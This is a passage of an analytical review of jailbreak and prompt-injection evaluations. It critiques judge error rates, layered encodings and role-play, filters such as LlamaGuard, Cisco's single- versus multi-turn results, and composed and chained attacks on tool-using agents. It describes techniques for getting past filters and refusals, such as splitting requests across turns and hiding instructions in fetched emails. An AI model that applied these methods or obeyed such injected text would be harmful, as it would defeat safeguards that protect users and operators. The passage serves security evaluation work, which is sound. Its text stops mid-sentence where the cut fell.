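A set of language models judges each reply in stages. They check for a refusal, decode the reply if necessary, and score it from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" is how far the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" is how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe, so a reply that endorses a crime can count as a successful attack even if it doesn't explain how to commit the crime.

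MLCommons measured the judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human labels on 859 replies from 15 seeds, 10 attacks and 12 models. Nine reviewers labelled 40 of the replies and agreed closely on which were unsafe (a reliability score of 0.88). A single person labelled the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies (its false-negative rate, or FNR) and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe (its false-positive rate, or FPR).

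If these error rates held throughout the benchmark, a standard correction would recover the true unsafe rate. As with PyRIT's scorer, the observed rate combines correct flags with false ones:

observed rate = (1 − FNR) × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

For the rate under attack, this is

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.164 − 0.379) = −0.1925 / 0.457 ≈ −0.42.

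A true rate of −42% is impossible. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies would report an ASR of at least 37.9% even if every reply were safe, but role-play, the most successful category, scored only 35.7%.

The error rates from the labelled set therefore can't hold across the whole benchmark. As long as the judge flags unsafe replies more readily than safe ones, its false-positive rate can't exceed the share of replies it flags. The limit is 18.65% for all attacked prompts together and 1.56% for plain requests about violent crimes. The labelled set probably contains a larger share of replies that are hard to judge, such as stories that half-answer the question, and fewer short refusals than the full benchmark. MLCommons also used this set to choose the judge, which would normally make the error rates look too low.

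What happens to the Resilience Gap depends on whether the errors are the same in both conditions. If they are, then

observed gap = (1 − FNR − FPR) × true gap,

so a judge that is better than chance makes the gap look smaller without changing its sign. With the error rates from the labelled set, an observed gap of 7.57 points would imply a true gap of 16.6. But those are the error rates that can't be right, and the judge is unlikely to be equally accurate in both conditions. Maple and colleagues say themselves that replies to jailbreaks are much harder to assess.

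If the judge's error rates differ between conditions, they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose 10% of replies are truly unsafe both at baseline and under attack, and the judge misses 16.4% of them in both conditions. If it wrongly flags 3.0% of safe replies at baseline and 11.4% under attack, the measured rates would be almost exactly the benchmark's 11.08% and 18.65%.

The judge's errors could also hide a larger gap. If it missed 40% of the unsafe replies to attacks, perhaps because some were in code, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe ones, an observed unsafe rate of 18.65% would mean a true rate of 25%. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than 7.57 points.

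Maple and colleagues caution against treating the unsafe rates as precise. They rely more on grades, which compare each model with a fixed reference model and so cancel some of the error that all models share. Errors that vary with the style of the reply would remain, and the attack they had to exclude is evidence that the judge is less accurate on some attacks than on others. The gap between role-play and encodings is more than 20 points, so judging errors could explain it only if error rates differed much more than in the example above. That is possible, since replies written as stories are among the hardest to judge.

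### Why the fall from version 0.5 isn't progress

The gap was much larger in version 0.5, published in October 2025. Goel and colleagues sent 1,200 seeds and their disguised versions to 39 open-weight models, and the share of safe replies fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of 19.8 points. All 39 models scored worse under attack than at baseline.

MLCommons changed the models, seeds, attacks and judge between the two versions, so the fall in the gap from 19.8 points to 7.57 is not good evidence of a year of progress. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier 19.8, and the larger models lowered the average.

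MLCommons aimed to test five large and five small models, but changes at the company hosting the models prevented two of the ten from completing the test, so the final mix was partly accidental. If all ten had completed it and the average for each class had stayed the same, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

Version 0.5 used a different judge with a similar problem. Its measured false-positive rate was 29.7%, higher than that version's baseline unsafe rate of 20.1%. MLCommons plans to change the seeds, attacks and judge again in version 1.1, so that version's gap won't be comparable with the 7.57-point gap either unless MLCommons also retests the older models.

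## Several transformations in one prompt, with and without a filter

Microsoft's original "difficult" attack combines past-tense rewriting with an encoding. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choio and colleagues, 2026) applied common transformations two at a time to test whether combining them makes an attack more likely to work.

Bugnot and colleagues applied 12 transformations, including translation, encryption, role-play and fictional framing, to 520 harmful requests, first one at a time and then in every ordered pair (12 × 11 = 132 combinations). They sent the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. They chose these old models partly because newer guardrails might have blocked all the weaker techniques, leaving little to compare.

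### Most pairs do worse than their stronger half

Fictional framing was by far the most effective technique when used alone, with an ASR of 46.6% on GPT-4, 63.1% on DeepSeek and 69.9% on GPT-3.5. The other 11 techniques averaged 3.4%, 7.3% and 9.8% on the same models. The judge counted an attack as successful only if the reply was harmful and served the original request, which is stricter than checking for a refusal.

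A pair counted as an improvement only if both transformations were recognisable in the final prompt and the pair's ASR was higher than that of either transformation alone. Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met this standard. No pair improved on its parts for all three models.

The results for fiction show why a combination should be compared with both of its parts. Adding fiction to a weaker technique raised the ASR, but the pair still did worse than fiction alone. Starting with fiction and then adding another technique generally lowered the ASR too. An attacker who had already found the best single technique would usually have succeeded less often by adding another.

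Many of the failures happened before the prompt reached the target. A language model carried out each transformation, applying the second to the output of the first. If the first step had scrambled or encrypted the text, the model often could not sensibly rewrite it in the second, and one of the two changes was lost. In the DeepSeek tests, the median pair kept both changes in only 134 of the 520 prompts. Techniques that work through meaning were more likely to be preserved. Pairs that included what the paper calls "gaslighting", which makes false claims to justify the request, kept both changes in about 420 prompts on average.

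A pair that fails in this way does so because the attacker's tools don't work together, so the failure isn't evidence of a good guardrail. Microsoft's default attack avoids the problem by encoding last, with a fixed algorithm. Bugnot and colleagues excluded the half of the pairs that lost a layer most often, but the 5% to 14% is a share of all 132 pairs. As a share of the remaining half, it would be about 10% to 28%, still a minority.

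Even that may overstate how well the pairs work. A pair counts as an improvement if it reaches an ASR of 1% when its two techniques score 0% and 0.4% alone. Chance will also produce some narrow wins, since a true ASR of 10% measured on 134 prompts has a standard error of about 2.6 points. And the pairs' ASRs cover only the prompts in which both layers survived, whereas the single techniques' ASRs cover all 520. If the surviving prompts contained easier requests, the pairs would look better than they are.

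The experiment stops at two layers because three would give 1,320 ordered combinations and four would give 11,880. The experiment doesn't measure how ASR changes from the second layer to the third, but for most pairs the second layer did not raise ASR.

Stacking can still produce very strong attacks when someone chooses the layers well, as the experts did in Timm and colleagues' leaderboard tests. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that 63 of the 1,000 random combinations (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the 500 expert-guided ones (77%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). The experts may have learned from their results as they went, so the difference may not come entirely from knowing which layers fit together. Even the experts found no universal jailbreaks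 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Hidden from the guardrail, readable to the target

A layer can help an attack by hiding the intent of the request from the guardrail. It can also hurt by making the request harder for the target to interpret. Let s be the probability that a prompt gets past the guardrail, and u the probability that the target then gives a usable harmful answer. The attack success rate is

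ASR = s × u.

If a further layer changes s₁ to s₂ and u₁ to u₂, it raises the ASR only when

s₂ / s₁ > u₁ / u₂.

Suppose one layer gets 30% of prompts past the guardrail and the target can answer 80% of those, for an ASR of 24%. Adding a second layer gets 45% past, but the target can answer only 40% of those. The ASR falls to 18%, even though the guardrail blocks fewer prompts.

The inequality also suggests why combining fiction with other transformations helped so little. An attack that already gets 70% of its prompts past the guardrail can improve that share by a factor of 1.43 at most, so even a modest loss of clarity cancels the benefit, while a weaker attack has more room to improve.

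How much an added layer obscures a prompt depends on the target. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models, using the 160 questions that Chouldechova and colleagues later examined. One attack encodes the question in Base64. Another adds two techniques to the encoding that dictate the reply's opening and style.

| Target | Base64 alone | Base64 with two added techniques |
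|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 15% |
| Vicuna 7B | 15% | 13% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 2% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11% | 6% |
| PaLM 2 | 1% | 4% |

The stack beats Base64 on seven of the nine models, and averages 28% to Base64's 16%. These two rows alone would suggest that safety degrades as attacks become more complex.

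Plain versions of the same questions succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, so the three-technique stack did no better than asking plainly on seven of the nine models. Llama 3 answered 39% of the plain questions, none of the Base64 ones and 15% of the stacked ones. The stack clearly beat a plain request only on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the strongest models in the group. The capability threshold would predict this, though refusals could also explain it.

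The two added techniques don't encode anything, and Chu and colleagues didn't test them without the encoding. These techniques alone may account for most of the attack's success on GPT-4. Bugnot and colleagues guard against misattributing success in this way by comparing the combination with each of its parts.

### Requests that take expertise to write

The request itself can also be complex. A June 2026 study of 15 open-weight models assembled 11,279 harmful queries and labelled each as simple or complex by the technical expertise needed to write it. Adding complexity raised the ASR by up to 26% on average across the models.

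That wording could mean a rise of 26 percentage points or of 26 per cent. From an ASR of 20%, the first gives 46% and the second gives 25%. The difference is smaller near the top of the scale. The best attack in the study averaged 97%, and if that were the figure for complex queries, the simple ones would have scored 71% on the first reading and 77% on the second. "Up to" also means this was the largest gain the study found, so a typical gain was presumably smaller.

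A more expert query may change the request as well as disguise it better. A general question about malware and a specialist's question about one component call for different answers, and a model might refuse the first but treat the second as ordinary technical work. The result still counts against the idea that only clumsy requests from amateurs get through. But it can't be added to the evidence on layered transformations, because the attacker has changed what the seed prompt asks for as well as how it looks.

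### Adding a separate filter

A filter in front of the model changes which disguises are worth using, because an attack has to get past both the filter and the model, which may recognise different things. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested four such filters with more than 22,000 prompts and ten attack methods. The filters were Meta's LlamaGuard, OpenAI Moderation, Perspective API (which scores text for toxicity) and a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable.

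LlamaGuard and OpenAI Moderation blocked 24% to 37% fewer harmful prompts when the prompts contained a jailbreak. LlamaGuard performed best of the four filters but blocked only 57.65% of the jailbreaks. Its 24% drop is probably in percentage points, because Yang and colleagues subtract to get other differences between percentages. If so, it blocked about 82% of the undisguised prompts.

LlamaGuard let through roughly 18% of plain harmful prompts and 42% of disguised ones, or 2.3 times as many. These figures describe the filter alone, and a disguise can also make a request harder for the model to understand. By the inequality above, a disguise still improves the attack's overall chance of success against this filter if the model behind it answers disguised requests more than 43% as often as plain ones.

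A rough calculation with Llama 3 combines the two sets of results. Without a filter, the plain questions succeed 39% of the time and the Base64 stack 15%. If LlamaGuard stood in front and its average rates applied, the figures would be

plain: 0.18 × 39% ≈ 7%

stacked: 0.42 × 15% ≈ 6%.

The filter makes both attacks less successful but removes nearly all of the plain request's advantage. With a target that reads Base64 more easily, the stack would succeed much more often than the plain request. The numbers are only illustrative, because the two studies used different prompts and the calculation assumes that the filter and the model err independently. Still, a test suite could show that complexity makes no difference against a bare model but a great difference when the same model is behind a filter.

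Yang and colleagues then improved LlamaGuard by adding a step that decodes or translates disguised text before it reaches the filter, and by fine-tuning the filter to recognise jailbreaks. The decoding step alone raised the share of jailbreaks blocked from 57.65% to about 76%. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 91.67%, and both together raised it to 92.09%. Defensive layers seem to overlap too, since decoding added less than half a percentage point after fine-tuning. Training on known kinds of attack may help much less against a new one, in which case decoding could matter more.

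### Why the ranking of attacks can reverse

The strongest attack against a model without a filter can fail completely once a filter is added. LAA, which starts from a jailbreak written by a person and improves it by automated search, had the highest average attack success rate (87%) of the 17 attacks that Chu and colleagues compared. It succeeded on every question put to DeepSeek-V3. PromptGuard, a filter that screens incoming prompts, can cut LAA's success rate to 0%.

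PAIR and TAP, the two iterative methods in PyRIT's difficult tier, kept attack success rates above 15% with all eight of the study's defences in place. On Llama 3, though, PAIR succeeded only 46% of the time, compared with 88% for LAA.

For a filter that only blocks prompts or lets them through,

ASR with filter = ASR without filter × share of successful prompts that the filter lets through.

An attack with an ASR of 100% falls to zero if the filter catches all its prompts. An attack with an ASR of 46% falls to about 15% if a third of its successful prompts get past the filter. The ranking reverses because the share of successful prompts that get past the filter has little to do with the attack's ASR without it.

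Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the prompts are. Attacks that start from the same human-written seed produce similar prompts, so a filter that recognises the pattern stops them all. PAIR and TAP generate new natural-language prompts for each request, which have less in common for a filter to detect.

Trained refusals seem to produce the same effect. AIM, a popular jailbreak template, succeeded 100% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 99% of the time on GPT-3.5, but never on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Chu and colleagues think those two models have in effect learned to detect such templates.

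Variety may not be the whole explanation, because the study allowed up to 50 revisions per question for methods that refine a prompt, while Base64 and the Base64 stack use a fixed format and get one try. LAA's 0% may not hold against an attacker who knows about the filter, since a search that rewarded prompts for both passing PromptGuard and breaking the model might find some that do both.

Chu and colleagues conclude that researchers should give seeded search attacks like LAA a lower priority. That is reasonable advice for a company that runs a model behind a filter. It is less reasonable for a model with public weights, because an attacker can run it without a filter, and the relevant figure is then LAA's 100% success rate on DeepSeek-V3.

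### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced the Safety Index, a benchmark that builds this difference into its method. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each model.

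A closed model may therefore outscore an open-weight one because of its filter, even if the two models refuse equally well. The comparison is a fair measure of access to harmful answers, but it is misleading as a measure of training. Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the API, the service through which software reaches a model, from refusals by the model itself. A developer whose protection comes mostly from the API would lose most of it if someone obtained the weights. The distinction also matters for layered attacks, because a disguise that defeats the filter may not affect the model's own refusals.

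The index combines four public evaluations with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals.

The overall score can't show whether safety falls as attacks become more complex, because it combines the adversarial evaluation with the others. Comparing the components wouldn't show this either, because they lack the clean division MLCommons has between a plain baseline and an attacked condition. One of the four public evaluations is a version of Scale AI's *Fortress*, which has more than 1,000 expert-written prompts that are already adversarial, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions.

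Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures more directly how well current safeguards for chemical and biological weapons resist attack. In November 2026, it estimated that a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards for chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure was 1.4%. These rates are far below most of those in the studies of older models, though the requests differ and Gray Swan's attacks include conversations as well as single prompts.

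## Single prompts against conversations in Cisco's test of 15 models

Conversations may be harder for a model to resist than single prompts, because the attacker can answer a refusal and build on earlier replies. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, tested this in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Working through a chat window, experienced human red teamers tried to get four versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Researchers had hardened all four versions against jailbreaks.

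Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same request, each starting from scratch. Reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes. Against CYGNET, a hardened model from Gray Swan, the red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although the paper that introduced the defence had reported a 0% attack success rate for automated attacks. Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks on the other three models themselves, and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. The human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined automated rate.

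The experiment replaced software with people and single prompts with conversations at the same time. Of the successful human attacks, 91.6% took more than one turn. But the red teamers were never limited to a single prompt, and they might have done well with one too. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. They suggest restricting human red teamers to one turn in future work, which would help separate the effects of the two changes.

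Their data do show that ranking defences by automated attacks can give the wrong order. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, another of the four hardened models, but the human attackers broke CYGNET more often.

### Cisco's results

Cisco, which sells networking equipment and security software, has compared single prompts with conversations in two studies. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the attacker's side of each conversation. The average ASR was 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for conversations, and all eight models had a higher ASR in conversation. The paper describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures for individual models give a range from 1.7 times (Google's Gemma 3 1B) to 8.5 times (Microsoft's Phi-4).

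Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, followed this with a test of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. The models also faced a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The ASR for single prompts ran from 2.19% to 64.91%, and the multi-turn ASR ran from 7.89% to 88.30%. These nine models include the largest changes in each direction:

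| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
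| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Attack success rates against the other four Claude models also rose, from below 4% to between 12.97% and 16.20%. At least ten of the 15 models therefore did worse in conversations than on single prompts, while all three of Amazon's Nova models did much better.

If each model counts equally, the mean ASR was 27.5% for multi-turn attacks and roughly 20% for single prompts. Most of the models had a higher ASR in conversation, and Cisco says in a blog post about the results that the pattern from the open models "holds in closed ones". But the mean rise was far smaller than the 51 points in the open-weight study, and the Nova models had a lower ASR in conversation, which none of the open models did.

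Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice because Cisco tested it with and without reasoning, a mode in which the model works through intermediate steps before it replies. With reasoning on, its multi-turn ASR was 44.83 points lower and its single-prompt ASR was about ten points lower. Reasoning may help a model notice where a conversation is heading, which would explain the larger difference in multi-turn ASR. Conley and Chang call this their cleanest comparison within a model family, since the rest of the test stayed the same. However, it is only one pair, and Grok with reasoning on still had the third-highest multi-turn ASR of the 15.

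### What counts as one multi-turn attack

Conley and Chang define a multi-turn attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt from turn to turn. But they count about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so an attack and a conversation are different units.

Each model had about 97 conversations, and Cisco's public leaderboard lists 96 categories of harm and five attack strategies for multi-turn tests. A "conversation" therefore seems to be a set of about five attacks on one harmful objective, mostly one for each strategy. The 2025 study had the same structure, with five strategies for each of 96 objectives.

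If so, the multi-turn ASR is a rate per attack, and the rate per objective is probably higher. Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% could mean that attackers achieved about 8% of objectives, if all five attacks on each of those worked, or about 38%, if only one did.

The number of attacks also determines how precise the rates are. Conley and Chang use the usual approximation for a 95% interval, where p is the observed ASR and n is the number of attempts:

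half-width = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The widest confidence interval for single prompts is ±2.11 points, for Nova Lite. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, which gives intervals of roughly ±4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and ±3 for Claude Opus 4.5. Chance can't explain a rise of 55 points.

However, the formula assumes that attacks are independent, and five attacks on the same objective probably aren't. In the worst case, all five would succeed or fail together. Each model would then have only about 97 independent results, and the multi-turn intervals would be more than twice as wide. Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn ASR would be 11.16% ± 6.3 points. Its nine-point rise would still exceed the margin of error, but not by much. The order of the eight models with the lowest multi-turn rates (7.89% to 16.20%) would be very uncertain.

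### Two different collections of attacks

A narrow interval doesn't make Cisco's single-prompt and conversation results comparable if the two tests measured different things, and Cisco doesn't claim that they pursued the same objectives. Cisco does say that it tested every model with the same harness and prompt banks, which makes comparisons between models fair. MLCommons sent the same seed prompts both in plain words and in disguise, so it could attribute the difference in results to the disguise.

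The single prompts and the conversations probably didn't match closely in subject. Cisco's leaderboard sorts single prompts into 21 types of content, such as hate speech and scams. Its 96 multi-turn categories are much narrower and include forest exploitation, gold trafficking and swatting (sending armed police to someone's home with a false report).

The choice of objectives could easily affect the results, because multi-turn ASR across the 15 models was 3.70% for bomb threats and 61.33% for murder. These rates are based on only 54 and 75 attacks, respectively, an average of five or fewer per model. Conley and Chang also caution that Cisco deliberately chose challenging prompts in sensitive areas.

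The single prompts also include many kinds of attack. The Cisco leaderboard lists 55 procedures for them, including direct questions, Morse code and other ciphers, and well-known role-play jailbreaks. Conley and Chang therefore compare one collection of attacks with another rather than with a plain baseline, and the single-prompt rate averages techniques of very uneven strength.

The best single-prompt technique, an impersonation template called "Imposter AI", had an ASR of 37.50% across the 15 models, higher than any of the five multi-turn strategies, which ranged from 20.04% to 29.89%. Some of this lead comes from picking the best of 55 procedures after seeing the results, and Imposter AI's prompts may have had easier objectives. Still, some of the apparent advantage of conversations comes from averaging the strong single prompts with weak ones that a competent attacker wouldn't use.

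The ranking of the five strategies is also slightly at odds with the idea that attacks succeed because they take multiple turns. Crescendo, which Microsoft puts in its difficult tier, was the least successful, even though it relies on gradual escalation and so needs several turns. Role-play was the most successful, and an attacker can set it up in a single prompt. Role-play and templates formed the strongest category in MLCommons' single-prompt benchmark.

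### Whether the judge was the same

Conley and Chang took their verdicts from labels already in Cisco's dataset and did not recheck them. They don't describe the judge or say how many replies a person reviewed. They ask readers to treat ASR as a rate under that labelling process, not as an absolute measure of harm.

In the 2025 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the attacks and scored the conversations. Chang and colleagues argue that this made the assessment objective and consistent. Using one model throughout does help with consistency, but an old model may score technical answers wrongly, and its scoring errors could coincide with its errors as an attacker. For example, if it wrongly classifies a vague reply as achieving the objective, it may end the attack there and record a success.

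Conversations are probably harder to judge than single replies. The harmful material may be spread over several answers, none of which is harmful alone, so a judge that reads only the last reply could miss a successful attack. A judge that reads the whole exchange might count a failed attack as a success because the attacker's messages look suspicious. Either error could change the measured gap between the success rates for single prompts and conversations.

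### What the opposite changes show

A more lenient judge or an easier set of objectives would tend to push every model's multi-turn ASR in the same direction, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 55.25 points and Nova Lite's fell by 34.74. A shift that affected both models equally would explain none of the 90-point difference between these changes.

This supports Conley and Chang's main claim that a model's single-turn ASR is a poor guide to its multi-turn ASR. Someone choosing by single prompts alone would prefer Gemini 3 Pro, with an ASR of 18%, to Nova 2 Lite, with 34%. In the multi-turn test, however, Gemini 3 Pro failed about nine times as often as Nova 2 Lite.

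It is weaker evidence that the number of turns is the cause. Nova Lite may be unusually vulnerable to some of the templates in the single-prompt bank, and Gemini 3 Pro to persuasion in ordinary language. Those differences might persist even if every attack had to fit in one message. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal".

They also recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models meet that criterion. The rule helps find models whose single-turn scores are misleading, but it ignores how high the rates are. It flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn ASR, and would pass a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests.

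### How a conversation might weaken refusals

One likely reason for the rises is that models learn to refuse mostly from short exchanges. Li and colleagues note that refusal training often uses single-turn conversations, and that some defences train specifically against single-turn attacks. A model trained this way may recognise a harmful request made in one message but miss one that emerges over ten.

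An attacker can exploit this by splitting a harmful request into a series of turns that each look harmless, which Li and colleagues call "Hidden Intention Streamline". A filter that checks only the latest message may not detect the attack.

The target's replies also become part of its context. Once it has written a story about a chemist, a request for more detail in the laboratory scene is a small step from what is already there, but the same request would look much more suspicious in a new chat.

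A refusal may reveal which part of a request caused the problem, and the attacker can then reword that part, even if the target remembers nothing. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which the attacker sees all the earlier replies but the target treats each message as a new interaction. The attacker's first message succeeded 0–1% of the time. Any successes in later rounds must come from better messages or extra tries, because the target doesn't remember earlier messages.

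Cisco's study can't distinguish these effects. A cleaner experiment would give the same attacker the same objectives and the same number of messages, but erase the target's memory between messages in half the runs. If the ASR were higher with memory, the accumulated conversation would be responsible. If it were about the same, the attacker's ability to adapt and try again would be enough to explain the rise.

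### Why a model might do better in conversation

The Nova results are harder to explain, and Conley and Chang don't offer a cause. The prompt bank may be part of the cause. Cisco chose its prompts for both breadth and high success rates. If those prompts had succeeded against models with weaknesses like Nova's, the Nova models would look worse in the single-turn test than in one with freshly written attacks.

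A conversation can also give a model more evidence of what the user wants. Five questions about a neighbour's lock, alarm and working hours show bad intent that a single question about locks would not. Any refusal also stays in the conversation, and the model may tend to stay consistent with it. Slow persuasion works best on a model that judges each message separately and can backfire on one that considers the whole exchange.

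The attacker may also be part of the cause. A language model in that role can drift from its objective, or spend several turns on a harmless version of it because the target readily complies. A fixed prompt avoids this problem because it always contains the request its author intended.

Capability may also affect the results. In the 2025 study, Gemma 3 1B had the lowest multi-turn ASR of the eight models, at 25.86%, and the smallest rise. Chang and colleagues suggest that this reflects Google's emphasis on alignment. But Gemma was also by far the smallest model in the group, and a model with one billion parameters may lose track of a long conversation or give answers too poor to count as harmful. Google's far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had the largest rise of the 15 closed models, which fits the capability explanation better than the one based on Google's priorities.

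Capability alone doesn't explain the multi-turn results either. GPT-5.4 had about twice the multi-turn ASR of GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano (24.68% against 12.18% and 12.61%), which would be expected if smaller models were worse at following an attacker's lead. Claude Opus 4.5, however, had a lower rate than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The differences among the Claude models are within the margin of error, so they give no evidence that larger Claude models are more vulnerable.

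### Base models and Cisco's interest in the result

Cisco tested what it calls base models, which lack the system prompts, content filters and other controls of a finished product, so a real application might block many of these attacks. According to Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who introduced the leaderboard, some cloud providers apply filters that a tester can't switch off. Results for models tested through those providers would reflect both the model and the filter. If such a filter is better at detecting harmful conversations than disguised single prompts, it could produce a pattern like Nova's, though Cisco gives no evidence that this happened.

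The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Cisco argues in its post that if no base model is safe under repeated attack, security has to come from outside the model, and says that the findings will inform products such as Cisco AI Defense. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang is more measured about such products, saying that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

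Cisco's data are still worth considering, because the company published the large falls for the Nova models, which complicate its message, and was open about the study's limits. But Cisco chose the prompts, ran the attacks and supplied the labels, so an independent replication with matched objectives would be more useful than another Cisco test with a larger prompt bank. The five developers did not immediately respond to CFO Dive's request for comment.

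### Gray Swan's tracker in late 2026

The models in Cisco's study are no longer the newest, and Gray Swan's tracker has more recent results. The tracker's headline figure for chemical and biological safeguards combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks for each of 54 models. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, had a figure of 2.3% for chemical weapons and 3.3% for biological weapons.

A combined failure rate can't show whether a model is weaker in conversation. Suppose half the attacks are single prompts and half are conversations. A model that fails 1% of the single prompts and 5% of the conversations has a combined failure rate of 3%, and so does a model with those two rates reversed. Cisco's results suggest that, at least among the models of early 2026, some are weaker in conversation and others are weaker against single prompts.

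Gray Swan's public competitions count attempts differently from Cisco's test. In November 2026, 4,508 red teamers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and recorded 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per attempt. Each user message counts as an attempt, so breaking a model with the tenth message of a conversation is one break in ten attempts, or 10%. Cisco's method would count the same conversation as one successful attack out of one. Long conversations therefore lower the competition's break rate even when they succeed, and the gap between its 2.8% and the 27.5% average in Cisco's multi-turn test isn't evidence that newer models resist multi-turn attacks better.

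## Simple, composed and chained attacks on tool-using agents

A jailbroken chatbot produces harmful text, but a hijacked agent can also use its tools to delete files or transfer money. The agent's model picks a tool and fills in its parameters, such as the amount and recipient of a transfer. The agent's software runs the tool, and the model reads the output before choosing its next step.

Anyone who can put text into that loop may be able to steer the agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker adds instructions that compete with those of the developer or user. An indirect injection hides them in something the agent fetches, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent and the user may have asked for nothing harmful. Tools don't make every attack easier. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) found that giving a small Llama model tools changed which requests were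 vulnerable. The success rate of one conversational attack rose from 51% to 56%, while that of Crescendo fell from 91% to 78%.

### One technique, two techniques or a whole path

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on agents into three tiers. A simple attack uses one technique on one part of the system, such as the user's message, the list of tools or a tool's output. A composed attack uses one technique to prepare for another. For example, an injected instruction might make a banking agent stop checking its inputs, so that it accepts a forged parameter. A chained attack follows the agent's workflow through several components, and each step is possible only if the previous one succeeded.

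Gasmi and colleagues used 3,250 scenarios set in finance and healthcare, of which 40% were simple, 30% composed and 30% chained. They ran each scenario three times and tested seven models that were current in mid-2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. DeepSeek-R1 judged the results, and its judgments agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 300 (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

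They connected the models to tools in two ways. With function calling, the developer describes the tools in each request to the model, and a single program manages the model, the tools and their permissions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in late 2024, puts the tools on a separate server that the agent contacts through a common interface. They tested both setups on the same scenarios, so any difference in results should come from the architecture.

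### Composition under the two architectures

Under function calling, the attack success rate rose from 56% for simple attacks to 70% for composed ones, while under MCP it fell from 60% to 51.32%. Gasmi and colleagues attribute the rise to tight coupling, which lets a compromise in one part of the program spread quickly to the rest. They think the boundary between agent and server under MCP made the second technique in a composed attack harder to carry out.

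That account is plausible, and in one case composed attacks succeeded where a single technique failed. Denial-of-service attacks, which try to exhaust a system's resources, never worked alone because the cloud providers intercepted them, but some got through when the attacker embedded them in a prompt injection.

But the paper gives different figures for the same tiers elsewhere. In a comparison with other benchmarks, simple attacks have an ASR of 45.3% under function calling and 38.7% under MCP, and composed attacks have 67.4% to 73.8%. The comparison doesn't split that range by architecture, but even its lower end is well above 51.32%. These figures imply that composition helps the attacker under both architectures, as the paper claims in its introduction. So whether MCP protects against composed attacks depends on which set of figures is right.

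The overall rates, 73.5% for function calling and 62.59% for MCP, don't settle the matter. If 73.5% were an average over all the attacks in a 40/30/30 mix, the chained attacks would have needed an ASR of

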